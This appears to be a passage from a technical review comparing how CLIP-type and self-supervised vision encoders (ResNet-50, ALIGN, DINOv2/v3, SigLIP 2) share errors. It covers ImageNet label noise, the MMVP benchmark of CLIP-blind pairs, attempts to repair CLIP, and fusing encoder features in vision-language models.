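The correlation φ with ResNet-50's errors falls from 0.77 for the retrained ResNet-50 to 0.37 for ALIGN. Even ALIGN's errors are far from independent of ResNet-50's, since its conditional miss rate is still more than twice what independence would give. An appendix to the study also counts joint failures for three pairs. These counts are lower than the table implies, but the pairs rank in the same order.

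The pair's accuracy of 83.4% is nearly seven points above ResNet-50's 76.5%. At least one of the two models was right on 87.5% of images, so always picking the better answer would have added only about four points more. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined models by averaging their scores for each class, so the more confident model's answer is used when the two disagree. Choosing between the two answers at random would have given 76%, the average of the two accuracies, so the whole gain depends on the more confident model usually being right.

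Comparing the models' confidences required first calibrating each model, by dividing its scores by a constant so that its confidence matched how often it was right. A builder comparing the written answers of two VLMs has no such scores unless the models expose them, and the VLMs' confidence may be less reliable.

### What the models specialised in

ResNet-50 and CLIP-S were each more confident on the images that only it got right. Two ResNet-50s with different starting weights showed almost no such pattern. CLIP-S did better on man-made things and ResNet-50 on nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect CLIP's training data is the cause, which OpenAI collected very differently from ImageNet. They found a similar split between CLIP-S and SimCLR, which supports that explanation, since SimCLR learned from ImageNet's pictures.

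The split is too weak to use as a rule for choosing between models. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues gave ResNet-50 more weight on nature and CLIP-S more weight on man-made things, they gained fewer than 15 correct classifications out of 50,000 images. Knowing that a picture shows an animal adds little information beyond the two models' confidences.

Weaker models could nonetheless help stronger ones. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a model that had 82.9% accuracy, added only models with at most 77.4%, and reached 86.7% with the combination. Mania and colleagues' results had suggested that weaker models would add little. The best additions differed in training objective, dataset or both. Features from different models also complemented one another. A classifier given half of ResNet-50's features and half of CLIP-S's did better than one given all the features of either model. *Fantastic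 Gains and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that in every pair of pretrained models it compared, each model correctly classified some images that the other misclassified, and that these images clustered in related classes.

### Objective, data or read-out?

The study offers little evidence that pairing a CLIP-type encoder with a self-supervised one would reduce shared errors as much as pairing ResNet-50 with ALIGN did. Only six models within the 74–78% range are on its top two rungs, and the only self-supervised one is SimCLR, which its developers fine-tuned on ImageNet labels. SimCLR shared slightly more errors with ResNet-50 than ViT-B/16 did, even though ViT-B/16 learned from the same labels as ResNet-50, with a different architecture. Training ViT-S/16 on a larger labelled dataset did not make a large difference either. Shared errors fell sharply only with CLIP and ALIGN, which changed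 both the objective and the data at once.

Other evidence suggests that training data matter even when the objective stays the same. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 CLIP-type models with 127 ImageNet models on images grouped by what makes them unusual. Relative to their overall accuracy, the CLIP-type models did better on six of ten factors, including texture and small objects, but worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects. CLIP-type models trained on the public LAION collection coped better with unusual shapes, while those trained on OpenAI's data coped better with unusual poses and backgrounds. Models trained on LAION subsets of different sizes followed the same trend. These are accuracies for groups of images, so they show that the models have different weaknesses but not how often two models fail on the same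 image. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025), which compares CLIP with DINO, notes that researchers need comparisons on billions of images to understand how supervision and the amount of data interact.

Part of the apparent independence also comes from how researchers turn features into an answer. ALIGN and CLIP-L classified images zero-shot, which means they picked the class whose written name best matched the image, without training on ImageNet's labels. This can cause errors unrelated to vision. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for the crane that is a bird and the crane that lifts loads, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them.

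Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also report results for CLIP-L with the same encoder but a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. Compared with the zero-shot version, its accuracy rises from 76.6% to 85.0%, and the correlation of its errors with ResNet-50's rises from 0.40 to 0.50. For ALIGN, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.48. Yet the conditional miss rate falls to 47% for both, because the trained classifiers make fewer mistakes overall. Someone choosing a second model for its low error correlation would therefore pick the zero-shot version, which catches fewer errors.

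### Many shared mistakes are wrong labels

Wrong labels make even accurate classifiers seem to fail together. Guo (2026) measured this effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, using two projects in which people relabelled ImageNet's validation images. Under the more thorough relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong, compared with 28% for the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified. The conditional miss rates in the table above are therefore probably too high.

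Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels and 36 models trained in other ways. The 36 were 22 CLIP-type models (including three versions of Meta's Perception Encoder) and 14 models pretrained on large image collections and then given an ImageNet classifier (including four versions of DINOv2). They averaged 79% accuracy on the full validation set. The next table shows how they did on images the 66 classifiers got wrong. The last column covers only images that both relabelling projects confirmed as showing the labelled object and no other.

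| Label-trained classifiers that fail | Images | Wrong labels | Accuracy of the 36 other models | Their accuracy on verified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 38% | 28% | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 42% | 22% | 44% |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 61% | 7% | 25% |

Without the label check, the 36 models seem to get almost none of the images right that all 66 classifiers misclassify. On verified images, they are right a quarter of the time, and the best of them about half the time, though only 41 images remain. The middle row is more reliable because it has 444 verified images. The 36 models are wrong on 56% of these, compared with 21% of the whole validation set. Encoders trained in other ways therefore misclassify many of the images that are hard for label-trained classifiers, even when the labels are right.

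The table can't show how much the different training helped, because Guo did not test more classifiers trained on labels on the same images. The 36 models also include some of the most accurate available, which would do better on hard images however they were trained.

Guo's results also cast doubt on Meding and colleagues' conclusion that wrong labels contribute little to the images that nearly all models miss. That conclusion relied on a program that flags suspect labels. Their "impossible" images made up 11.5% of the validation set, which is also the share that at least 50 of Guo's 66 classifiers get wrong. People found wrong labels on 42% of Guo's images, so wrong labels probably account for a large part of the "impossible" images too.

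### Current encoders

Recent comparisons of leading encoders mostly report each one's accuracy separately. Siméoni and colleagues tested DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on an encoder's frozen features. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because ResNet-50 models misclassified them, DINOv3 scored 86.9% and SigLIP 2 84.6%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, they scored 79.0% and 78.6%. Each encoder misclassifies about 21% of ObjectNet, but the images they misclassify may differ.

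*Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tests whether encoders can match photographs of nearly identical dwarf statues. DINOv3 most often confused two figures that share a plinth, while SigLIP 2 most often confused a group statue with one of its members. SigLIP 2's accuracy also varied more with who had taken the photographs, by 6.2 points compared with 1.7 for DINOv3. These differences suggest that the two encoders fail under somewhat different conditions, but a list of typical confusions doesn't give the number of errors they share.

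Two studies from 2026 give figures for joint errors, though both involve the older CLIP. *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026) supplements CLIP with a memory of example images. When the memory used CLIP's features to find similar examples, at least one of CLIP and the memory was right on 65.0% of images. With DINOv2's features, the figure was 71.0%. DINOv2 supplied correct answers that a second use of CLIP did not, although it may just be better at finding similar images. The combined system was right on only 65.2% of images, because it had no reliable way to select the correct source.

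*G2D* (2026) compares CLIP with a Qwen VLM on eight classification benchmarks. CLIP averaged 59.4% and Qwen 63.1%, and at least one of them was right on 74.6% of images. Both were wrong on the other 25.4%, so Qwen missed about 62% of the images CLIP missed. It would have missed 37% of them if the two models' errors were independent. Some of that excess comes from averaging over easy and hard benchmarks. The two models' twenty most common confusions overlapped by only 10.3%, so they may often have given different wrong answers.

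*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) uses a second encoder only to check CLIP's predictions. It uses features from DINO or another self-supervised encoder to compare the image with typical examples of each class, then uses the similarity to flag CLIP's overconfident mistakes. The study measures how well this signal separates right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to a grader's job than classification accuracy is.

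None of these studies measures how often SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and Perception Encoder misclassify the same natural images. Measuring this would take little extra work, since anyone who computes the accuracies already has each encoder's prediction for every image. ImageNet-A would be a fairly good test set. In Guo's audit, one annotator found wrong labels on 10% of the images whose labels could be judged, about the same share as in ImageNet itself. ImageNet-Hard would be a poor choice because its builders kept images that CLIP had failed on, and about 36% of its labels are wrong. Correcting the labels moved Guo's CLIP-type models from 3.7 points below the accuracy expected from their ImageNet scores to 2.1 points above it.

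Even a precise count on ImageNet-A would leave out most of what a VLM's users ask about. Two encoders that both recognise a corgi are both right on a classification test, even if neither encodes which way the dog is facing. Two encoders may also disagree about the breed while both encode the direction correctly.

In one comparison, Guo gave six VLMs, four of which use a CLIP encoder, 50,000 questions about photographs instead of asking for class labels. Each model failed about a third of the questions, so if their errors had been independent, all six would have failed together on about 0.1%, but they did on 13.4%. Many of these failures may reflect unclear questions, because on two-thirds of the questions that all six failed, fewer than half of the ten human annotators had given the official answer. This was true of only 1% of the yes-or-no questions that all six failed.

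## What do CLIP-type and self-supervised encoders each fail to see?

To find out which details an encoder loses, researchers have searched for pairs of images that look different to people but have nearly the same features. *Eyes Wide Shut?*, the best-known example, searched for pairs that CLIP confuses. A later study also searched for pairs that a self-supervised encoder confuses.

### How researchers found CLIP-blind pairs

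The search compared one summary vector per image. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers took images from ImageNet and from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web pictures, and computed similarities with OpenAI's CLIP and with DINOv2. They kept pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for DINOv2, and called these CLIP-blind pairs. The search used the low DINOv2 similarity, instead of a person's judgement, as evidence that the images look different. The researchers reasoned that if two images look different but have nearly the same CLIP vector, CLIP must have encoded at least one of them ambiguously.

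The researchers then inspected pairs by hand and wrote questions about the details that differ, such as whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. The resulting benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model earns a point only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. The four human volunteers averaged 95.7% on single questions, which would correspond to about 92% of pairs if their mistakes fell at random.

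In late 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V got 38.7% of pairs right. Google's Gemini also scored above the 25% expected by chance, while LLaVA-1.5 (24.7%), InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Google's Bard scored below it. A model can score below chance because, if it can't distinguish the two images, it will tend to give the same answer for both and get one right and one wrong. If it did so on every pair, it would get half the questions right but no pairs.

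The researchers also checked whether the wording of the questions caused the errors. Swapping the order of the two options changed GPT-4V's score from 38.7% to 40.3%, and labelling them with numbers instead of letters gave 37.3%, so a preference for the first option explains little. These checks don't rule out other biases in the language model, such as a tendency to answer that a butterfly's wings are open.

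### Nine patterns that CLIP-type encoders find hard

The researchers gave the questions to GPT-4, which grouped them into nine visual patterns. They then built a companion test, MMVP-VLM, for CLIP-type encoders without a language model. It has 15 pairs of images for each pattern, with a short description of each image. An encoder earns a point if it matches both images in a pair to the right descriptions. The table shows how many pairs three of the ten tested encoders got right, and the best result among all ten. The three encoders all used images of 224 by 224 pixels.

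| Pattern | Example of what it covers | OpenAI CLIP | SigLIP | DFN | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Which way a dog faces | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Presence of specific features | Whether an element is in the image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| State and condition | Whether the ground is wet | 3 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Quantity and count | How many objects there are | 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
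| Position and relation | Where one object is relative to another | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Colour and appearance | What colour an object is | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Structure and physical traits | What parts or shape an object has | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Text | What letters or symbols appear | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | Where the photographer stood | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| All 135 pairs | | 26 (19.3%) | 51 (37.8%) | 53 (39.3%) | 53 (39.3%) |

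Better training data seem to account for much of the improvement. DFN's developers used a trained network to filter image-caption pairs from the web. MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, has an encoder of the same size and differs from DFN mainly in its data, but it scored only 25.2%. The loss probably matters less. When *Data or Language Supervision* replaced CLIP's loss with SigLIP's and kept the same images, the resulting VLM's average score fell slightly, from 41.4% to 40.8%.

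Some of the improvement also comes from how the researchers chose the pairs. They selected images that OpenAI's CLIP had confused, which puts that model at a disadvantage relative to SigLIP and DFN. SigLIP would probably score lower on pairs selected because it had confused them.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that larger networks and datasets helped only with colour and state, and that the other seven patterns remained hard for all ten encoders. The evidence is strong for orientation, specific features and text, where no encoder got more than four of the 15 pairs right. It is weaker for viewpoint, where DFN got eight pairs right and OpenAI's CLIP got two. Fifteen pairs per pattern is also a very small sample, and scores varied even between versions of the same model. OpenAI's 336-pixel version of CLIP got three colour pairs right, compared with eight for the other version, and six state pairs,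 compared with three.

### Do VLMs inherit CLIP's weak patterns?

Across the nine patterns, CLIP's scores correlated at 0.87 with LLaVA-1.5's and at 0.71 with InstructBLIP's, the two VLMs built on CLIP's encoder. But the correlation was 0.79 for Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, two closed models, and only 0.31 for GPT-4V. Bard and Gemini may use a similar encoder, or these patterns may be hard for most models whatever encoder they use, and the correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

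With only nine patterns, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 for InstructBLIP and from about −0.4 to 0.8 for GPT-4V, so even the difference between these two could be due to chance.

A correlation between two systems' scores across visual patterns, such as orientation and colour, doesn't show whether they fail on the same images. Suppose CLIP and a VLM each fail on half of the orientation questions and a tenth of the colour questions. Their scores for each pattern would match perfectly even if they failed on opposite halves of the orientation questions.

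### What the search leaves out

CLIP-blind pairs prove that DINOv2 separates some images that CLIP confuses. They can't show how often this happens, because the search discards every pair that both encoders confuse. Suppose CLIP gives nearly the same vector to both images in 100 pairs of visibly different images. If DINOv2 also confuses 90 of those pairs, the search returns the other ten. If DINOv2 confuses none, the search returns all 100. A large enough image collection would supply 150 pairs for a benchmark in either case, even though DINOv2 confuses 90% of the pairs that CLIP confuses in the first case and none of them in the second.

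MMVP may be especially likely to exclude pairs of images that differ in left and right. DINOv2 is trained with flipped images, which discourages it from encoding direction, and *Data or Language Supervision* found that its own DINO encoder was less sensitive to changes in orientation than CLIP. If both encoders give a photograph and its mirror image similar vectors, MMVP leaves the pair out, so it could understate how often the two types of encoder fail together on questions about direction.

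The same bias can be useful in training. *Learning to Group and Order* (2026) trains VLMs on pairs of images chosen to be close in CLIP's features, with a penalty for pairs that are also close in DINO's. This worked better than choosing pairs by CLIP similarity alone. The paper's explanation is that the penalty favours images with related meanings but different layouts, parts and boundaries. DINO's features tend to capture these differences, so the pairs are useful as hard examples but don't represent ordinary images well.

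A high similarity also doesn't prove that CLIP has lost the detail. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 18 degrees apart, and a classifier might use that difference. VLMs commonly read the features of individual patches, which can hold more than the summary vector. Mason and colleagues tested encoders on rotated and mirrored objects and found that all of them were significantly less accurate with the summary vector than with the average of the patch features.

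A model can also answer wrongly when its encoder's features do distinguish two images. Replacing CLIP with DINOv2 in LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, raised its MMVP score from 5.5% to 13.4%, which is still below chance even though the image pairs were chosen because DINOv2 separates them. The swap also made the model worse at following instructions, so the MMVP paper went on to test mixing the two encoders' features.

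### What self-supervised encoders miss

Self-supervised encoders are most clearly weak at reading text and recognising things by name. Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv2 and DINOv3 with Perception Encoder, a CLIP-type model, on signs, logos and products. They also tested whether each encoder could find other photographs of the same landmark or place. The table gives mean average precision for those photograph-matching tests, which is higher when the matching photographs rank nearer the top.

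| Test | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), accuracy | 78.2% | 87.5% | 94.8% |
| Logos (Logo-2K+), accuracy | 52.9% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| Logos (FlickrLogos-32), accuracy | 83.6% | 86.3% | 99.0% |
| Products (Products-10K), accuracy | 70.8% | 74.5% | 80.6% |
| Products (RP2K), accuracy | 91.4% | 94.7% | 93.1% |
| Oxford landmarks, hard set, precision | 58.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |
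| Amsterdam places (AmsterTime), precision | 48.9% | 56.5% | 23.1% |

Siméoni and colleagues attribute the gap on signs and logos to the lack of captions, which makes it harder for an encoder to learn what written characters stand for. The shapes of the characters may be less of a problem. In Mason and colleagues' tests with rotated and mirrored strings of letters, DINOv3 did about as well as CLIP, and both kept the relevant information up to their last layers. DINOv2 had this information in earlier layers but lost it by the last one.

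These encoders learned from different images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions. *Data or Language Supervision* trained a CLIP encoder and a DINO encoder of the same design on the same 10 million images. With linear probes, their ImageNet accuracy was nearly equal, at 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. But CLIP was far better at identifying car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%). Captions often contain such names, which would train CLIP to encode the small visual differences between similar cars or birds.

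The study also searched for disagreements in both directions, using image pairs with a similarity above 0.8 for one encoder and below 0.5 for the other. Pairs with high similarity only in CLIP tended to share a type of object or a piece of text. Colours and visual style were what tended to match in pairs with high similarity only in DINO, which could be called DINO-blind pairs. The study uses all these pairs as illustrations, not as a benchmark. A benchmark of DINO-blind pairs would have MMVP's flaw in reverse, because it would leave out every pair that CLIP also confuses.

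A small test supports the pattern. For images that each showed a different letter or digit, the average similarity between image vectors was 0.877 for DINO and 0.713 for CLIP, so DINO separated the characters less well. For grids, dots and other repeating patterns, the similarities were nearly equal, at 0.478 for DINO and 0.497 for CLIP, which shows that DINO doesn't simply give all images more similar vectors.

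In a VLM with LLaVA-1.5's design, CLIP and DINO differed mainly on questions that require reading text, where the CLIP version scored 47.5% and the DINO version 40.0%. On general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts, the two were within half a point. The gaps also depend on the language model. When Qwen2-7B replaced Vicuna-7B, the gap in reading text shrank to 3.8 points, but CLIP led by 3.9 points on general questions. The study doesn't report how many questions both the CLIP and DINO versions got wrong.

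Self-supervised encoders have remained weak at reading text when they directly replace CLIP-type encoders. *Mind the Heads* (2026) replaced a VLM's SigLIP 2 encoder with DINOv2 at the same image resolution and found severe deficits, especially on text.

Much of that weakness seems to come from the choice of training images. Fan, Tong and colleagues (*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, 2025) used DINOv2's method to train encoders on two billion web images from the MetaCLIP collection, without the captions. They connected each encoder to the same language model and averaged its scores on four tests of reading text and charts. The released DINOv2 scored 21.2%, and their largest encoder, with seven billion parameters, scored 39.4%. SigLIP scored 39.5% at the same image resolution.

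Fan and colleagues then trained smaller, two-billion-parameter encoders on selected images. The encoders scored 26.8% after training on the full collection, 33.2% after training on only the images that contained text, and 40.4% after training on only charts, tables and documents, which made up 1.3% of the collection. A CLIP encoder of the same size scored 36.1% after training on the full collection. They didn't train CLIP on the selected images, so captions might still have helped there. But a self-supervised encoder can learn to support reading if enough of its training images contain text.

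A builder who wants encoders with different weaknesses therefore has to consider their training images as well as their objectives. DINOv2 handles text poorly, which makes its mistakes different from CLIP's, but many of those extra mistakes add nothing useful. Training DINOv2 on CLIP's images removes some of them and could also make the two encoders' remaining mistakes more alike. Fan and colleagues found that their encoders' features became more similar to language models' representations of the matching captions as training progressed.

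### Attempts to repair CLIP

Several groups have tried to restore the missing details to CLIP itself. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Feedback Helps CLIP See Better*, introduced DIVA, which uses an image generator to train the encoder. The generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. DIVA adds random noise ε to an image x, producing a noisy version x_t, and gives the generator CLIP's features of the original image, written c(x). The generator then predicts the noise, and training minimises its error:

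$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x,t,\varepsilon}\left[\left\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\phi\big(x_t,\,t,\,c(x)\big)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here t sets the amount of noise, and ε_φ is the generator's prediction. The generator's weights stay fixed, so training reduces the error by changing CLIP's encoder. If CLIP's features don't encode which way a dog faces, the generator has less information for reconstructing the dog, and the error tends to be larger. The method needs no captions for the images.

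If the generator receives too many of CLIP's patch features, it can reconstruct the image easily, and training changes CLIP little. When Wang and colleagues supplied all the patch features, OpenAI's CLIP scored 20.0% on MMVP-VLM, compared with 25.9% when they supplied a random selection. In *GenHancer*, Ma, Ge and colleagues (2025) supplied only the summary vector to a small generator that they trained from scratch. They found that better reconstructions often went with worse encoders.

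*un²CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) started with a generator that already reconstructs images from CLIP's summary vector, kept it fixed, and trained CLIP to produce more useful vectors for it. Training the generator too improved the reconstructions slightly but lowered the score from 32.6% to 27.4%, probably because CLIP's vectors drifted away from those of its text encoder.

The next table shows how many pairs OpenAI's CLIP got right before and after each repair. The last column gives MMVP results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained the same way with each version of the encoder.

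| Version of CLIP | MMVP-VLM, of 135 | Orientation only, of 15 | LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 | 2 | 37 |
| DIVA | 35 | 2 | 47 |
| GenHancer | 43 | 2 | 46 |
| un²CLIP | 44 | 0 | 47 |

The last column is better evidence of inherited weaknesses than the correlations between patterns, because only the encoder changed. LLaVA-1.5 got about ten more pairs right with a repaired encoder, so the original encoder was responsible for at least some of its failures. But it still failed on more than two-thirds of the pairs, whichever repair was used. None of the repairs helped this CLIP model with orientation, and un²CLIP failed on the two pairs that the original got right.

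The MMVP-VLM gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Wang et al. and Ma et al. compared settings on the same 135 pairs they used to report results. Changing only how often GenHancer's training used each noise level moved its score between 20.7% and 31.9%. Other tests suggest that part of the improvement is real. On questions about depth and distance, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 58.7% to 60.2% with DIVA, 61.2% with un²CLIP and 63.2% with GenHancer.

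A repair can also damage abilities that MMVP-VLM doesn't test. DIVA left CLIP's average accuracy on 27 classification datasets unchanged at 69.3%, but GenHancer made CLIP worse at outlining objects in an image. When Li and colleagues tested this using an existing method called ClearCLIP, the average overlap with the correct outlines was 30.8% for the original CLIP, 21.1% for GenHancer and 34.3% for un²CLIP.

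SigLIP gained less from these repairs. DIVA raised its score from 37.8% to 40.7%, and GenHancer's main version raised it to 42.2%. Ma and colleagues suggest that SigLIP's summary vector, which combines the features of all the patches, makes reconstruction too easy. SigLIP may also have gained less because the pairs were never selected to be hard for it, so its starting score was not artificially low.

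Other fixes change CLIP's design or train it to match another encoder. *DiffCLIP* (2025) changes the attention layers to cancel irrelevant signals, and reports a 5.7% improvement over a standard CLIP model trained on the same images. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trains CLIP to align its features with DINOv2's, and raises the scores of three CLIP models by 2.2 to 3.0 points, or three to four pairs.

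If a VLM uses a CLIP encoder trained to imitate DINOv2, and its grader uses DINOv2, the VLM may make fewer mistakes, but the grader may miss a larger share of those that remain. None of these studies measured this effect on the grader, because they tested each repaired encoder on its own.

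## What does fusing CLIP-type and DINO-style features in one model gain?

CLIP drops some details that DINOv2 keeps, and DINOv2 is weak at reading text and naming things, so since 2023 researchers have tried giving one language model the features of both. This usually raises accuracy a little, most clearly on questions about where things are. The effect of the second encoder's different training is harder to isolate, because many comparisons also change the image resolution, the layers used or the first encoder.

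### How fusion works

Suppose CLIP and DINOv2 both divide an image into the same N patches. For patch i, CLIP produces the vector cᵢ and DINOv2 produces dᵢ. A model that fuses the two has to turn both sets of vectors into visual tokens for its language model.

Additive fusion takes a weighted average of the two vectors and passes it through the adapter. If the adapter is a single matrix W, the token for patch i is

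$$h_i = W\big(\alpha c_i+(1-\alpha)d_i\big)=\alpha W c_i+(1-\alpha)W d_i$$

where α is CLIP's share of the mixture. The language model still receives N tokens. But the encoders learned separately, so the tenth number in a CLIP vector has nothing to do with the tenth number in a DINOv2 vector, and the same matrix has to translate both.

Interleaved fusion gives each encoder its own adapter, A or B, and alternates the adapters' outputs in the order A(c₁), B(d₁), A(c₂), B(d₂) and so on. The two sets of features stay separate and keep their spatial order, but the language model has to process 2N tokens.

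Channel concatenation joins the two vectors for each patch end to end and feeds the longer vector to one adapter. With a linear adapter, this gives

$$h_i=\begin{bmatrix}W_c & W_d\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}c_i\\ d_i\end{bmatrix}=W_c\,c_i+W_d\,d_i$$

The token is again a sum, but the model learns a separate matrix for each encoder. Additive fusion is the special case in which W_c = αW and W_d = (1−α)W. The number of tokens stays at N, so builders can add encoders without lengthening the language model's input.

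Some designs instead use cross-attention, where each feature from one encoder collects information from the other encoder's features across the image. This works even when the encoders divide the image into different grids.

### Mixture-of-Features

*Eyes Wide Shut?* tests additive and interleaved fusion under the name Mixture-of-Features. For the additive version, the researchers trained LLaVA with seven mixtures of CLIP and DINOv2. They scored each one on MMVP, the benchmark of CLIP-blind pairs, and on an instruction-following test.

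| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP, pairs right | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9% | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 62.5% | 15.0% | 76.4 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 87.5% | 16.5% | 69.3 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

With 75% DINOv2 features, the model got about 28 of the 150 pairs right, compared with about eight for CLIP alone, but it followed instructions less well. Pair accuracy and instruction following fell above 75%, so the 75% mixture also beat DINOv2 alone on both.

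All seven scores are below the 25% that random guessing would give, so the improvement is hard to interpret. A model that gives the same answer for both images in a pair gets that pair wrong. Because DINOv2's features differ between the images, adding them could make the model's answers differ for reasons irrelevant to the question. If a model gave different answers on 37% of pairs but matched them to the images at random, it would get half of those pairs right and score about 18.5%, close to the best mixture's score. The additive results are therefore consistent with better vision but don't establish it.

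Interleaving CLIP and DINO-style features raised LLaVA's MMVP score from 5.5% to 16.7%, while its instruction-following score went from 81.8 to 82.8. Separate adapters may explain the difference from additive fusion. The extra tokens alone probably don't explain the MMVP gain, because giving CLIP a larger image, which increased its tokens from 256 to 576, raised the score only to 6.0%.

The gain was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5, a stronger model. Interleaving raised its score from 24.7% to 28.0%, or from 37 pairs to 42. With 150 pairs, the 95% margin on either score is about seven points, so a gain of five pairs could easily be chance. Instruction following fell from 84.7 to 82.7. The fused model used smaller images, 224 pixels on a side instead of 336, which may have held it back. Still, the repairs to CLIP alone did at least as well, adding about ten pairs in a smaller version of LLaVA-1.5.

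### From two encoders to five

*From CLIP to DINO* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described COMM, an early design that used channel concatenation. COMM took features from all 24 layers of CLIP and the last six layers of DINOv2. It normalised each layer's features, passed them through a linear layer, and added up each encoder's layers with learned weights. A small network then adjusted the DINOv2 sum, COMM joined it to the CLIP sum, and a final linear layer converted the joined vectors to the language model's size.

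Jiang and colleagues also tested each encoder alone with its layers merged in this way, which helps separate the effect of adding a second encoder from that of using more layers. The results in the table come from short training runs.

| Features | Locating a described object | General questions (VQAv2) | Spotting absent objects (POPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one layer | 47.3% | 68.8% | 82.3% |
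| CLIP, merged layers | 70.0% | 69.5% | 83.4% |
| DINOv2, merged layers | 72.8% | 68.0% | 83.3% |
| Both (COMM) | 72.8% | 70.1% | 83.6% |

Most of the improvement in locating objects came from using more of CLIP's layers. Adding DINOv2 contributed another 2.8 points, but the fused model located objects no better than DINOv2 alone. On general questions, it beat the better single encoder by 0.6 points. The fused model therefore had most of the strengths of both encoders, but it rarely did much better on a task than the better single encoder.

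Later designs used more encoders. Prismatic VLMs (2024) joined CLIP's features to DINOv2's by channel concatenation, according to the survey *From Perception to Cognition* (2025). Cambrian-1 (2024) combined CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt through cross-attention. Eagle-X5, from the same year, used channel concatenation to join five encoders, none of them DINO-style: CLIP, ConvNeXt, EVA-02, SAM (trained to outline objects) and Pix2Struct (trained on screenshots). The ConvNeXt in Cambrian-1 and Eagle-X5 is a convolutional network trained on image-caption pairs, so it is a CLIP-type encoder despite its different architecture.

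The survey also describes two ways to avoid running every encoder. Some models route each image to the most suitable encoders, while others use a single encoder trained to reproduce the features of several.

### Fusing SigLIP 2 with DINOv3

The closest recent test of the pairing this question is about comes from Deria, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CoME-VL*. They started from Molmo, an open VLM, and used cross-attention to add DINOv3's features S_D to SigLIP 2's features S_L:

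$$V = S_L+\tanh(\gamma)\cdot\text{CrossAttn}(S_L,\,S_D)$$

The learned number γ starts at zero, so the model begins with SigLIP 2's features alone and gradually adds DINOv3's. Compared with the original Molmo, the fused model scored an average of 4.9 points higher on charts, diagrams, tables and other images, 4.5 points higher on counting, and 4.8 points higher on pointing to an object within three pixels. Processing time rose from 1.26 to 1.52 seconds per example.

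These gains don't show how much DINOv3 contributes, because Deria and colleagues don't report a version with the same SigLIP 2 layers but without DINOv3. They do report versions that use different layers of each encoder. Higher-numbered layers are closer to the encoder's output.

| SigLIP 2 layers | DINOv3 layers | Counting | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–27 | 0–9 | 84.2% | 52.4% |
| 0–22 | 0–9 | 87.0% | 56.7% |
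| 22–27 | 10–23 | 87.2% | 57.0% |
| 0–22 | 10–23 | 87.7% | 57.2% |
| 0–27 | 10–23 | 87.8% | 58.6% |

Switching from DINOv3's early layers to its later ones raised the pointing score by 4.5 points when the model used only SigLIP 2's last layers, but by only 0.5 points when it already used SigLIP 2's earlier layers. SigLIP 2's earlier layers and DINOv3's later layers therefore seem to supply much of the same information. A builder could get much of the benefit by using more layers of the encoder already in the model, as Jiang and colleagues' results also suggest.

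DINOv3 does seem to contribute something to the fused model. When Deria and colleagues kept SigLIP 2 but replaced DINOv3 with the original DINO, a weaker self-supervised encoder, counting accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.9% and chart accuracy from 57.2% to 54.2%.

Other recent tests show gains mainly in locating things. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) reports a weighted average over four tests of finding a described object. At 224 pixels, SigLIP scored 44.3% alone and 53.6% with DINOv2. Raising the resolution to 384 pixels brought SigLIP alone to 52.8%, nearly as large a gain, although combining the two changes might raise the score further. *MiD-VLM* (2026) looks for misinformation in image-caption pairs. Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP barely changed its overall score. The score for picking out the misleading words rose from 0.805 to 0.838, but the score for judging whether a pair was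 misleading at all fell slightly, from 0.977 to 0.965.

Only one of these projects checks whether a differently trained second encoder is better than a second CLIP-type one. *VidTAG* (2026), which estimates where a video was filmed, uses CLIP with DINOv2. Replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP made the estimates worse, even though the features were similar in size. That supports mixing training objectives, but the system has no language model, so the result may not carry over to VLMs.

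### Leading models use one encoder or none

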